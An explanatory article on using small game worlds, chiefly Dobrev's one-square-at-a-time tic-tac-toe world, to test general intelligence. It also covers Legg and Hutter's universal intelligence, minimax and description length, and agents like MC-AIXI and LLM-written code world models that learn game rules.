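# Small game worlds as tests of general intelligence

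## Agents, worlds and the question of what one small game can show

In artificial intelligence research, a toy world is a world, such as a board game, small enough that its designer can write down every rule. Researchers have written programs for such worlds since the 1950s, and the results repeatedly raise the question of how much success in one small game shows about ability elsewhere. Tic-tac-toe is a convenient example. Two players take turns marking squares on a three-by-three board, one with crosses and the other with noughts, and the first to get three in a row wins.

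A programmer can easily write a program that never loses at tic-tac-toe by giving it the rules, the winning lines and a way of picking moves. A program that starts with only a few actions and a few input signals has to work out what its actions do, that there is a board, that an opponent answers its moves, and which arrangements of marks win, before it can win on purpose. Dimiter Dobrev, of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, built a tic-tac-toe world for such a program, in which the player sees one square at a time. Dobrev (2005) noted in *AI in arbitrary world* that many programs already played the game very well, but wanted one that could handle as large a class of worlds as possible, ideally including the real world.

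A program's play is evidence of general ability only if the program had to discover the game. A specialist program is one whose designer built in the rules or strategy of a particular world. When such a program plays tic-tac-toe, it uses its programmer's knowledge of the game, and it would win just as often if it could do nothing else. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) made this point about chess in *Universal Intelligence*. Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, whereas Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until engineers reworked it.

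A score in one game does not show whether a program is a general learner or was built for that game, and the less general program can even score higher. In *The IQ of Artificial Intelligence*, Dobrev (2018) imagined a match between a chess program and a general learner that has never encountered chess. The chess program has the advantage because its opponent needs time to learn how to play. So a judge needs to know what each program started with as well as how often it won.

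### The loop between agent and world

Such a test usually involves an agent, which is the program under test, and a world, which is whatever the agent interacts with (most of the literature says "environment"). In each turn, the agent performs an action, the world changes, and the agent receives an observation and a reward, a signal of how well it is doing. According to the survey *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), the view that intelligence arises from this interaction has been popular for about twenty years.

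Legg and Hutter illustrated the loop with a coin game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will show, winning both coins if the guess is right. The actions are the guesses 0, 1 and 2, the observation is how the coins land, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so an agent does best by always guessing 1. If each coin lands heads more than two times in three, 2 becomes the better guess, but only an agent that keeps count of the results, rather than always guessing 1, will find this out.

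Both ways of playing are policies. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history of observations, rewards and actions so far. "Always guess one" ignores the history, while counting heads uses it.

Dobrev (2004), in *A Definition of Artificial Intelligence*, took the world apart in a similar spirit. Dobrev's world has four pieces: a set S of internal states, a starting state s₀, a function World(s, d) that gives the next state when the agent performs action d in state s, and a function View(s) that gives what the agent observes in state s. At each step, then,

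sᵢ₊₁ = World(sᵢ, dᵢ) and vᵢ = View(sᵢ).

In ordinary tic-tac-toe, the state is the contents of the board, World adds the agent's cross and the opponent's reply, and View shows all nine squares. If the designer changes only View, so that it shows a single square, the rules stay the same but the task becomes far harder. The other eight squares are now hidden state, the part of the world's state that the current observation does not show. People deal with hidden state all the time, as in Dobrev's example that nobody sees behind their own back.

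An agent that cannot see the board needs a model of the world to keep track of it. The model is the agent's own description of how the world works, which it uses to predict the results of its actions. Dobrev pointed out that if two worlds produce the same observations for every possible sequence of actions, the agent cannot distinguish them by any experiment. A model that predicts every observation correctly is therefore as useful to the agent as a true description, even if the world works differently.

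An experimenter cannot explain the aim of a game to a program that has no language, so Legg and Hutter had the world send it a number as a reward, much as a trainer gives a dog treats. Dobrev instead marked some observations as good and others as bad, with victory among the good ones. In both cases the goal comes from outside the agent. Drawing on research on animals, Legg and Hutter point out that this makes a poor score ambiguous, because the agent may have failed at the task or may never have discovered what the task was.

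Worlds also differ in whether the same action in the same state always has the same result. It does in a deterministic world, while in a random world chance decides among several possible results. Dobrev (2005), in *Formal Definition of AI*, began with deterministic worlds that consist of an endless series of separate games, each starting from the same state. There a program can play at random until it wins once and then repeat the winning moves forever. It needs no model or understanding, and it is perfect wherever victory is possible. Dobrev found it suspicious that such a simple program could satisfy a definition of intelligence, and widened the definition to include random worlds, where moves that won one game may lose the next.

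### Planning by looking ahead

A model lets an agent try out moves before it makes them. The classic method for board games is minimax, which generations of games researchers grew up on, according to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020). Course notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) illustrate it with tic-tac-toe. The program starts from the current board and draws a branch for each of its legal moves, then for each possible reply, and so on until every line of play ends. It scores the finished games, say 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and works back to the current board. A position where the opponent moves next takes the lowest value among the positions that follow it, and a position where the program moves next takes the highest. The program then plays the move with the highest value. In chess the tree is far too large to finish, so the program stops at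 some depth and estimates how good each position is.

Taking the lowest value means assuming that the opponent always finds the worst reply for the agent. Expected-value planning instead averages the values of all replies, weighting each by its probability.

The two methods can recommend different moves on the same board. Suppose one move leads to a certain draw, and another leaves the opponent five replies, four that lose and one that wins. Minimax values the moves at ½ and 0 and selects the draw. Against an opponent who picks replies at random, the expected values are ½ and ⅘, so the program should choose the second move. An expert will find the winning reply, so the program should take the draw against one.

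Dobrev's April 2005 paper on the tic-tac-toe world proposed minimax, although the opponent there moves at random. By October Dobrev had switched to averaging over the possible replies, arguing that an arbitrary world is not an adversary. For example, a person who drives to work goes to the parking lot first, and walks on to the bus stop only if someone has stolen the car. Someone who planned for the worst case every morning would go straight to the bus stop. The argument seems right, but unlike minimax, averaging requires the agent to know how likely each reply is, and in an unfamiliar world it can learn that only from experience.

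### Turing machines and description length

Phrases like "any world" and "the simplest model" are vague unless there is a common way to write down worlds and models. The usual choice is the Turing machine, an imaginary computer that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into squares, each with one symbol on it, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite list of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* has two states and starts on a blank tape. In the first state, it writes 0, moves right and enters the second state. There it writes 1, moves right and returns to the first, so it prints 010101… forever.

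Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that anything computable can be computed by some Turing machine. Dobrev relied on it to look for intelligence only among programs. A world can be a program too, and in the October 2005 paper the agent and the world are both Turing machines, slightly modified so that they exchange one symbol at each step.

Once worlds and models are programs, their lengths can be measured. The description length of a thing, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine. Take two strings of a million digits each. The first repeats 010101…, and a very short program can produce it by writing "01" half a million times. The second records a million coin tosses, and the shortest program for it will almost certainly have to contain nearly the whole record.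 There are 1,048,576 different strings of 20 binary digits but only 1,023 binary programs with fewer than 10 digits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a description that short. Nearly all strings are patternless in the sense that no much shorter program produces them. Legg and Hutter noted that changing the reference machine lengthens descriptions by at most a fixed amount.

Description length gives an agent a way to choose among the many programs that fit its observations but predict different things about what comes next. Dobrev sketched an agent that goes through all deterministic Turing machines from the smallest upwards, adopts the first that reproduces its experience so far, and plans a few steps ahead with that machine as its model. This method is simple to describe but impractical to run. In an earlier program of Dobrev's, which only predicted the next number in a sequence,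 the search became unmanageable once the machine it was looking for had a size above five.

### "An arbitrary world"

*Home Page of Dimiter Dimitrov Dobrev* dates Dobrev's definition of artificial intelligence to the November 2000 issue of *PC Magazine Bulgaria*. An English version of the article, *AI - What is this*, defines artificial intelligence as a program that "in an arbitrary world will cope not worse than a human". The 2004 paper added that the world must be fair, without fatal errors and not too complicated for a person.

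Dobrev's definition differed from others in that it did not require knowledge. Dobrev wrote that most people think of a university professor when they hear the word "intellect", but Dobrev thought of a newborn baby, which knows nothing but can learn. In the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, an interrogator questions a hidden machine and tries to tell it from a human being. A machine that did not speak English would do badly however quickly it learned, so in Dobrev's view the game defines an educated intellect, as if someone defined a computer by the films and games that come with it.

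Turing (1950) had seen the distinction in the paper that introduced the game, where he suggested that programmers might simulate a child's mind and then educate it, instead of imitating an adult's. He hoped the child's brain would be like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. He thought rewards and punishments could do part of the teaching but would be too slow to do all of it. He mentioned two possible starting points, chess and spoken English taught through good sense organs, and recommended trying both. Dobrev later presented the arbitrary-world definition as an answer to Turing's question about the child.

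Intellect is harder to separate from education than the example of the baby suggests. Turing left open how much to build into the child machine, and allowed that it might start with a complete system of logical inference. The distinction also depends on how long an agent has to learn. Legg and Hutter observed that solving a hard problem at once is a matter of experience, while solving it after an unlimited number of tries may take very little intelligence. They cared about how quickly an agent adapts. Humans are also a poor standard of comparison, because the people available have all had an education. Dobrev conceded in 2018 that humans never start from scratch, and that even a newborn has had some training in the womb.

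Dobrev kept revising the definition. The October 2005 paper replaced the human with a numerical pass mark, and Dobrev (2024), in *The AI Definition and a Program Which Satisfies This Definition*, asked for a computable policy close enough to the best one. In *True AI should not be a winner, but a loser*, Dobrev objected to defining intelligence by success, arguing that a program may be intelligent and still do badly because it is pursuing another goal.

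### Three uses of a toy world

There are three ways to use tic-tac-toe in an argument about intelligence, and a result that settles a question for one use may not settle any for another.

If intelligence means coping in every world of some class, and tic-tac-toe belongs to that class, playing it well is a small part of being intelligent. How small a part depends on the definition. Dobrev's definition covers every fair world, so a clear failure at tic-tac-toe would disqualify a program, though playing it well would be almost no evidence of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's universal measure adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable worlds and gives simpler worlds more weight, so a failure at tic-tac-toe only lowers the agent's score. Deep Blue gets nearly all the reward available in chess, but its total score is still very low. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes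 that the same formula also works as a measure over a restricted set of worlds.

A toy world can also be a proxy, where a score is evidence of an ability that the test does not measure directly. University exams work this way, and Dobrev pointed out that they share a weakness with any fixed list of test worlds. For every finite list, someone can write a program that handles those worlds and little else. Dobrev called such programs crammers, after students who learn the answers by heart. The proposed remedy is to choose the shortest program that passes. If the test worlds are numerous and varied enough, a crammer would need a separate solution for each, so the shortest program should be a real learner. But finding it means searching through all the shorter programs, which Dobrev admitted is useless in practice. The remedy also fails with a single test world, since the shortest program that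 wins at tic-tac-toe may well be one that only plays tic-tac-toe.

Dobrev also argued from the large world to the small one, telling readers of the April 2005 paper that they could surely master the tic-tac-toe world because they already managed in the real world, which is much more complicated. But Dobrev wrote in the same paper's abstract that most people cannot manage in the tic-tac-toe world. If competence in a large world does not reliably carry over to a small one, inferring competence in a large world from success in a small one needs at least as much evidence.

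Finally, a toy world can be a simplified setting for studying a method. Dobrev's 2005 paper mainly uses its game this way. The hidden squares force the player to build a model, and the game is small enough for a reader to follow each step of the construction. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether tic-tac-toe resembles anything else. But the paper ends with the claim that the resulting program "will be not that far from AI", which uses the game as a proxy and no longer just as a way to study a method. To support the claim, somebody would have to test the same program, unaltered, in worlds its designer did not have in mind.

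## Tic-tac-toe seen one square at a time

Dobrev published the tic-tac-toe world as World 2, an example program included with the Prolog compiler Strawberry Prolog. Readers could try the task themselves before judging how hard it would be for a program. World 2 shows a panel with five lamps, three checkboxes and a button labelled "Next Step". The player ticks any combination of boxes, presses the button and watches the lamps. Three of the lamps are named Victory, Loss and Bad Move, and the player should light Victory as often as possible and the other two as rarely as possible. The player has to work out what the checkboxes and the two remaining lamps, which are yellow, mean.

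### Behind the panel

The hidden game is tic-tac-toe against an opponent called Tom, who always makes a random legal move. The player has an eye that looks at one square at a time. The first yellow lamp is on if that square holds a cross, the second if it holds a nought, and neither if it is empty. Each of the eight combinations of the three checkboxes is a command. Four move the eye left, right, up or down. A fifth puts a cross in the square under the eye, and Tom immediately replies with a nought. A sixth starts a new game, and the last two always fail.

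A command that fails lights the Bad Move lamp and leaves the world unchanged. Moving left from the left column fails, as does putting a cross in an occupied square or asking for a new game before the current one is over. The Victory lamp lights when the player wins, the Loss lamp lights when Tom wins, and both light after a draw. The finished board stays until the player asks for a new game, so the player has time to look around and work out why the game ended as it did.

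Dobrev advised people to start with an easier example, World 1, where the pattern of lamps reveals the whole internal state. Five lamps can show only 32 patterns, so a five-lamp world of this kind has at most 32 states. With eight commands, a player could experiment to fill in a 256-entry table of what each command does after each pattern. This method does not work in World 2, as a short example shows. The example assumes that the eye starts in the top left square, and its pairing of boxes (A, B and C) with commands is invented.

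| Step | Boxes | Lamps | Behind the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Bad Move | Unused command |
| 2 | A | Bad Move | Left, from the left column |
| 3 | B | none | Right, to the top middle square, which is empty |
| 4 | A | none | Left, back to the top left square |
| 5 | A, C | first yellow | Cross in the top left; Tom takes the top middle |
| 6 | A, C | first yellow, Bad Move | The square already holds a cross |
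| 7 | B | second yellow | Right, to Tom's nought |
| 8 | B | none | Right, to the top right square, which is empty |
| 9 | B | Bad Move | Right, from the right column |
| 10 | A, B | none | Down, to the middle right square, which is empty |
| 11 | B, C | Bad Move | New game, but this one is not over |
| 12 | A, C | first yellow | Cross in the middle right; Tom takes the bottom left |

A newcomer sees only the boxes and the lamps. Box A fails at step 2 and works at step 4. Ticking A and C together lights a yellow lamp, which looks like progress, but the same command fails when the newcomer repeats it. Then box B lights the other yellow lamp for the first time, for no apparent reason. That lamp shows a nought that Tom placed two steps earlier, in a square that was empty when the newcomer looked at it in step 3. Ticking box B with both yellow lamps dark works at step 3 but fails at step 9. After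 twelve steps the newcomer has made five bad moves and does not know how to win.

Someone who knows that the game is tic-tac-toe can make sense of all this, but still has to keep the board in mind. After step 12, Tom's second nought could be in any of six squares.

The panel hides much of the game's state. When the game is waiting for the player's next cross, the board has as many noughts as crosses. There is one such board with no marks, 72 with one of each, 756 with two, 1,680 with three and 630 with four, for a total of 3,139. Some of these already contain three in a row, and removing them leaves 2,423. The eye can be in any of nine positions, so there are 21,807 possible states. The yellow lamps have only three patterns, so on average each pattern is compatible with more than 7,000 states. Even a player who knew everything about the game would need eight eye movements to inspect the whole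 board.

But Tom is a weak opponent. Because crosses go first, a player who put each cross in a random empty square would win about 58 percent of games and lose about 29 percent, without remembering the board or knowing what a line is. Winning more often than losing in World 2 is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood the game.

### A model built from small parts

Dobrev planned to build the model of the world from parts small enough for a program to find each one by searching. Most of the parts are finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input.

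The first automaton tracks the eye's column. It has three states, for the left, middle and right columns, and only the commands "left" and "right" change its state. Its table has 24 entries, one for each combination of three states and eight commands, and each entry can take three values. That makes 3²⁴, or about 282 billion, possible tables, although many of them describe the same automaton with its states renamed. Dobrev thought a program could find automata of this size by brute force or by a cleverer method. An automaton for all nine positions of the eye would have 72 entries with nine values each, or about 5 × 10⁶⁸ possible tables, which is far too many to search. Splitting the position into a column and a row makes the search possible.

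The program also needs a way to recognise the right table, and Dobrev used the Bad Move lamp for this. When the column automaton is in its first state, "left" always fails, and in the other two states it always works. A table chosen at random will hardly ever have such a regular connection with the lamps. An agent that has lost its place can also use the failure to find out where it is. A second automaton of the same kind keeps track of the row, using "up" and "down".

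A third automaton has two states, one for a game in progress and one for a game that is over. Its state changes in response to the lamps as well as the commands, since a flash of Victory or Loss marks the end of a game. The agent can use this state to determine when it may ask for a new game. Some rules need no memory, such as the rule that putting a cross fails if the agent sees a cross. Dobrev treated these as automata with a single state. With these automata, an agent can play without bad moves, but it does not yet know what is on the board.

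A single automaton for the board would need up to 3⁹, or 19,683, states. Dobrev instead proposed one automaton for each of the nine squares, with the states empty, cross and nought. These automata form a second level because their inputs include the states of the first three automata. The automaton for the top left square, for example, takes as input whether the column automaton is at "left" and the row automaton is at "top". The agent can check the square's automaton when both are true, because it should see a cross if the automaton is in the state "cross". While the eye is elsewhere, the automaton's inputs do not always determine whether its square is still empty, because Tom may have moved there. Dobrev therefore made the automaton non-deterministic, so the same input can lead to more than one next state.

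The twelve automata have only 35 states between them, but their combinations can represent 354,294 situations, more than enough for World 2. They still allow for impossible events, such as Tom adding four noughts at once. To rule these out, Dobrev used a formula of first-order logic, which can make statements about all squares and all moments:

∀T ∀A, B (appear(O, A, T) & appear(O, B, T) → A = B)

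T stands for any moment, and A and B stand for any squares. A nought appears in a square at moment T if the square has a nought at T and did not have one the moment before. The formula means that if noughts appear in A and B at the same moment, then A and B are the same square. So Tom can add at most one nought at a time. The agent also needs a rule that Tom replies to each cross unless the game is over. If it knows both rules, it can infer that exactly one of the squares it remembers as empty now has a nought, and it can stop looking once it finds the new nought.

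To understand why it wins and loses, the agent also needs the concepts of a line and a diagonal. Dobrev named these concepts but did not show how a program would form them. Rows and columns are fairly easy, because all the squares in a column share one state of the column automaton. For a diagonal, the agent must match the states of the column automaton with those of the row automaton, but it discovered the two automata separately, and their states have no common numbering. Once the agent has these concepts, it can plan its moves. Dobrev suggested minimax for this.

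### From a model to a player

The paper describes no running program that carries out this plan. Strawberry Prolog's *How to develop AI*, an undated page, says that the programs supplied with the two worlds "cannot cope well even in these simple example worlds". It offers a $249 software licence free to anyone who makes an essential improvement to one of these programs.

*The Definition of AI in Terms of Multi Agent Systems* (Dobrev, 2012) describes a second attempt, from 2008, which produced an automaton for the position of the eye, a description of what each square contained at each step, and formulas for the conditions of victory. Dobrev considered this a correct model of the rules but could not turn it into a program that played the game. Another of Dobrev's programs, *Generator of simple implications*, tries to discover the rules while it plays. Its page explains how to run it for 20,000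 steps but gives no score. Other researchers' programs have learned games by playing them, but there is little evidence that this method succeeds.

Dobrev also chose the parts knowing the answer in advance, which is a further reason for doubt. The nine automata for the squares do little more than record what the agent last saw in each place, which would be useful in almost any world with places in it. The formula about noughts and the concept of a diagonal are much more specific to tic-tac-toe. A program that was not given them would have to pick them out from a huge number of others, including many that fit a short history by accident. The plan shows that a compact model of World 2 exists but leaves open whether a program could find it unaided.

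Planning is hard even with a model. In 2012 Dobrev estimated that each move on the board takes about ten steps, because the eye has to travel first. The six useful commands can form about 60 million sequences of ten steps, so a program that looks ahead step by step has too many to search before it reaches the opponent's first reply. It has to plan moves on the board instead, and use the eye movements to carry them out.

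Dobrev's solution was to have the agent imagine a second agent that puts down the noughts. The first agent would assume that the second was a friend until the second played against it. In the 2012 version of the world, the opponent had its own eye, which also saw one square at a time, and had ten steps in which to move. The opponent saw crosses as noughts and noughts as crosses, so one program could play both sides and learn from both.

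Tom tries neither to help nor to hinder his opponent, so averaging over his replies works better than minimax for planning against him. Every opening move in tic-tac-toe leads to a draw under perfect play, so minimax gives all nine the same value, while averaging can give them different values. The 2012 paper recommended averaging for players who move at random.

But the averaging method in Dobrev's October 2005 paper does not quite fit World 2 either. Dobrev assumed that the agent sees the result of every random event immediately, and thought it made no sense to allow random changes that the agent could detect only later. Tom's replies are such changes. After the first cross of a game, Tom's nought may be in any of eight squares, and the lamps look the same wherever it is. One could describe the world differently, so that Tom's choice stays open until the agent sees the nought or can infer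 where it is. The agent would face the same probabilities, but it would have to plan with a set of possible boards instead of one known board, and looking around would become part of the plan.

### The same game in another code

Some of the difficulty of World 2 comes from the panel. Its two lamps have four combinations, but a square has only three possible contents, so one combination never occurs. Its three checkboxes have eight combinations for six useful commands, so two commands always fail. An agent has to discover these facts, although they have nothing to do with tic-tac-toe. Dobrev (2013) returned to the same game in *Giving the AI definition a form suitable for the engineer* and changed the form of its inputs and outputs.

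The new version replaced the two yellow lamps with one signal that has the value 0 for an empty square, 1 for a cross and 2 for a nought. Another signal gave the result of the game. In place of the checkboxes, the agent had four separate outputs, for vertical movement, horizontal movement, putting a cross and starting a new game. It could use several at once, for example to put a cross and then move diagonally. It had 36 possible combinations at each step instead of eight, but the rules became shorter. The rule against putting a cross in an occupied square now read

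cell(t) ≠ 0, put_cross(t) = 1 ⇒ bad_move(t+1) = 1

The new version has three parts. By Dobrev's count, the old version needed six: two for the lamps, three for the checkboxes and one for the result. A program that tries short rules first would therefore find the new version sooner.

Dobrev compared a bad code to shuffling the numbers from 0 to 99. People could get used to writing the two digits in reverse order, because the numbers would still follow a pattern. If someone shuffled all hundred numbers arbitrarily, learning to count would be very hard, even though there would still be only a hundred numbers.

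The argument is convincing, but Dobrev did not run a learning program on both versions, so it is unclear how much the new code helps. Even that comparison would not be entirely fair, because an agent that can do several things in one step needs fewer steps. A good code also gives the agent some knowledge. Separate outputs for horizontal and vertical movement reveal that the world has two independent directions, which the agent in World 2 has to discover by bumping into the edges. An agent that succeeds in the new version has therefore had some help from its designer, though one that fails in World 2 may have failed because of the checkboxes.

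The 2013 paper also changed the role of bad moves. In World 2 the player is supposed to avoid them, but Dobrev now called it a mistake to treat them as punishment. A person feeling their way through a dark room touches the walls on purpose. The agent must explore in the same way to find the column automaton, because if it never tried to move left from the left column, it would never discover the edge. In the new version a bad move carries no penalty and does not count as a step. The only restriction is that the agent must not repeat a failed move until it has made a correct one.

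### From tic-tac-toe to chess

*How does the AI understand what's going on* (Dobrev, 2018) later applied the same idea to chess. The agent again sees one square at a time, now out of 64, but instead of putting a cross, it picks up a piece and puts it down somewhere else. One can describe this world as a list of all possible positions, or as 64 places with a few variables that record what is in each. Both descriptions allow the same situations, but Dobrev found the second much easier to understand. The second description follows the same principle as the nine automata for the tic-tac-toe board.

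In *Language for Description of Worlds*, Dobrev (2020) reduced the actions to six: four for moving the eye and two for lifting and dropping pieces. At first the agent plays both sides. It has no goal, because Dobrev wanted to deal with what is going on before what to do. Chess has about 10⁴⁵ positions, and including the position of the eye raises the number of states to about 10⁴⁷. No computer could store a table of that many states, and no agent could gather enough experience to fill it in.

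Dobrev therefore wrote a description by hand. In the journal version, *Language for Description of Worlds. Part 2* (Dobrev, 2023), the description consists of 24 small modules, six simple rules, and two arrays that store the contents of the board and the lifted piece. One module is the earlier column automaton, now with eight states, which an agent can again discover by running into the edges. Others describe how the pieces move or what they look like. A program uses this description to run the version of the game in which one agent plays both sides. The agent makes random moves and learns nothing.

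Dobrev left the learning program to future work and warned against playing "with marked cards", since the designer would already know what the program had to find. A program built with that knowledge might understand only this one world. Dobrev hoped for a program that could understand the chess world and others close to it. A later preprint, *AI That Thinks in Its Mind* (2025), makes the task harder by having the agent play without seeing the board.

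## Programs that learn a game's rules by playing it

Other researchers have built working programs that learn a model from interaction and then plan with it, as Dobrev intended for World 2. Their worlds differ from World 2 in important ways, and they gave their programs very different amounts of help, from a way of coding the inputs and outputs to the complete written rules.

### A scaled-down AIXI

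AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, plans with a mixture of all computable worlds and gives simpler worlds more weight. No computer can run it. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues built an agent that follows the same principle and runs on a workstation. It uses a much smaller mixture of worlds and samples possible futures instead of considering them all.

The agent stores its actions, observations and rewards as one long string of binary digits, and predicts the next digit with prediction suffix trees. To use a tree, the agent reads the history backwards until it reaches a leaf, which holds the probability that the next digit is 1. In a small example with three leaves, the agent needs only the last digit if it was 1, and the last two if it was 0. Any history that ends in 10 leads to a leaf with the probability 0.3.

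The agent learns these probabilities by counting. If a leaf's context has come up before, followed by a zeros and b ones, the estimate is

(b + ½) / (a + b + 1).

A new leaf starts at ½, and one that has seen three ones and one zero stands at 0.7.

The agent does not know in advance which tree suits its world, so it uses a method called context-tree weighting to average the predictions of all trees up to a chosen depth D. A tree whose shape takes Γ digits to describe starts with weight 2^−Γ, so trees with shorter descriptions start with more weight. With D = 3, the example above needs five digits and starts at 1/32. Trees that predict well then gain weight. The starting weights are a crude version of AIXI's preference for worlds with short programs.

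The number of trees grows roughly as 2 to the power 2ᴰ, so the agent cannot go through them one by one. But the trees share most of their branches, and a single large tree can do the averaging for all of them. Each node n stores the probability

P(n) = ½ P_stop(n) + ½ P(n0) × P(n1).

P_stop(n) is the probability of the digits seen at node n, calculated from that node's own counts on the assumption that earlier digits do not matter. P(n0) and P(n1) are the probabilities for the two branches that look one digit further back. Each node thus gives equal weight to stopping and to looking further. A new digit changes only the nodes along one path, so an update takes about D steps.

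The version in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) used one tree for all digits. The later agent uses a separate tree for each digit of the observation and reward, which worked as well or slightly better.

To choose an action, the agent plays out many imaginary futures. It tries an action, draws an observation and a reward from the model's probabilities, tries another action, and continues to a fixed horizon. For each imagined history h and action a, it records the average total reward that followed. When it returns to h in a later simulation, it picks the action with the highest value of

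scaled average reward + C √(log T(h) / T(ha)).

T(h) counts the visits to h, T(ha) counts how often the agent tried action a there, and C is a constant. The second term is large for actions the agent has rarely tried, so the search concentrates on promising actions but still tries the others. When a simulation goes beyond the stored histories, the agent chooses actions at random. After hundreds or thousands of simulations, it performs the action with the best average, an approach that suits a random opponent like Tom.

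Veness and colleagues tested the agent in nine small worlds. In the eight below, it earned nearly the best possible reward after the amount of learning shown.

| World | What the agent sees | Steps of learning | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | Nothing useful | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| Maze with cheese | Walls around its cell | 2,500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger behind one of two doors | A clue that is right 85% of the time | 25,000 | 1.12 |
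| Tiger, with a chair to get up from | The same clue, only while seated | 50,000 | 3.97 |
| Four-by-four grid | Nothing useful | 25,000 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | The whole board | 500,000 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, biased opponent | The opponent's last move | 10,000 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | Its card and the opponent's action | 5,000,000 | 0.06 |

The tic-tac-toe opponent moved at random, as Tom does. The agent received 2 for a win, 1 for a draw, −2 for a loss and −3 for an illegal move. A win takes at least three moves, so nobody can average more than ⅔ per move. The agent averaged 0.60, close to that limit, while a first player who chose random empty squares would average about 0.17. The agent had therefore learned to play well, but it needed half a million moves to learn a game in which the first player has to choose a move in only 2,423 positions.

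The agent also saw all nine squares on every turn, so there was no hidden state, and it did not have to discover that its surroundings included a board. The game required little planning. When the designers replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that compares only first moves, the score fell from 0.60 to 0.59. In the tiger world with the chair, where the agent must listen before it stands up and opens a door, the same change lowered the score from 3.97 to −0.97.

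Other worlds in the set had hidden state. In the four-by-four grid, every cell looked the same, so the agent had to work out where it might be from its past moves. The ninth world was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ states, in which the agent sensed only nearby walls, visible ghosts, and food that it could see or smell. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

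World 2 would be much harder for this agent than its tic-tac-toe result suggests. If each step took eight digits, three for the checkboxes and five for the lamps, the longest context in these experiments, 96 digits, would cover twelve steps. Each cross takes about ten steps, so most of a game would lie outside the context. A longer context would not help much, because the agent would treat two routes to the same board as different histories and have to learn about each separately. Veness and colleagues acknowledged that the agent would need a prohibitive amount of experience in a world that requires a large suffix tree.

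The designers gave the agent no rules or strategy for any of the worlds, but they chose the binary code and set the context length, planning horizon and amount of random exploration for each world. In tic-tac-toe, the code gave each square its own digits in the observation and its own action. Under the designers' schedule, about three in five of the agent's moves were still random after half a million training steps. They switched exploration off before measuring its score.

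### Language models that write the rules

A few lines of code can express a rule like "three in a row wins", which a suffix tree cannot express compactly. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a game's rules as a Python program, which a conventional search algorithm then used to choose moves.

The language model received a written description of the rules, along with records of five complete games between random players. It also received a fixed list of functions to write, including ones that return the legal moves, the next state and the reward. The system turned every recorded step into a test of whether the program predicted the right state, observation, reward and legal moves. When a test failed, the system gave the error to the language model, which tried again. The system kept several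 versions of the program and usually worked on those that passed most tests or had gone through few revisions. It could call the language model at most 500 times.

The researchers tried ten games, including four they had invented so that the language model could not have seen them in training. In five games, the players could see the full state of the game. The programs for tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, a generalised tic-tac-toe and a generalised chess predicted every step of a separate test set, and the backgammon program predicted 99.93 percent. Tic-tac-toe took two calls to the language model on average.

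The researchers tested how well the programs supported play by running 100-game matches between the search player and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the same rules and records but chose its moves directly. The search player won every game of backgammon, Connect Four and generalised chess. However, Gemini forfeited all of its backgammon games and 189 of its 200 games of generalised chess by failing to provide a legal move. These results show that the written programs kept to the rules, but they provide little evidence about strategy. In tic-tac-toe, where neither player forfeited, the search player won five games and drew the other 195.

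In backgammon, the player built by Lehrach and colleagues did worse than one that runs the same search on the game's true code. Their detailed results show it losing 92 games out of 100 when it moved first and 93 when it moved second, although they describe the two players as about equally good. A program can play poorly even when its model of the game predicts more than 99.9 percent of steps correctly, but it is unclear from the results whether the few errors caused the poor play.

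For the other five games, which had hidden information, the language model also wrote a function to guess what the player cannot see. The function uses the player's own actions and observations to propose a complete history, including the opponent's moves and the deal of the cards. The system replays this history in the game program to check that it produces what the player saw. A guess that passes this test is possible but not necessarily likely. A planner in World 2 would face the same difficulty with Tom's noughts.

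The table gives the results when the recorded training games included the hidden information. The last column shows how the resulting player did against an opponent that made random legal moves.

| Game | Test steps predicted | Guessed histories that fit | Against a random player (moving first; second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 100% | 8.2 points to 2.4; 8.1 to 2.8 |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | +0.9; +1.1 per game |
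| Quadranto (new) | 100% | 98.6% | 27 wins, 3 losses; 31 wins, 6 losses |
| Hand of war (new) | 98.1% | 93.6% | 33 wins, 57 losses; 33 wins, 62 losses |
| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 53.8% | −4.9; −16.0 per game |

In Hand of war, the player lost to Gemini and to an opponent that moved at random, even though its program predicted 98 percent of the test steps. In gin rummy, where scoring takes several complicated stages, the system used all 500 calls without producing a correct program. Its accuracy on the test steps was 79 percent according to the paper's text, but 74.6 percent according to its table. The player still beat Gemini by more than 120 points a game, but only because Gemini forfeited nearly every time. Forfeits decided every gin rummy match, since a penalty of 123 points per forfeit fully accounts for all the average scores. The player forfeited 94 of its 100 games against the search that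 used the true rules.

An agent in World 2 gets no record of the hidden state. Lehrach and colleagues also tested this situation by removing the hidden information from the training records. The proportion of guessed histories that fitted new observations fell from 100 to 67 percent in bargaining and from 54 to 10 percent in gin rummy. In gin rummy, the player forfeited nearly every game against the random opponent. In hand of war, by contrast, the player beat the random opponent by more than two to one. The researchers suggested that without the hidden records, the language model could invent a simpler set of states.

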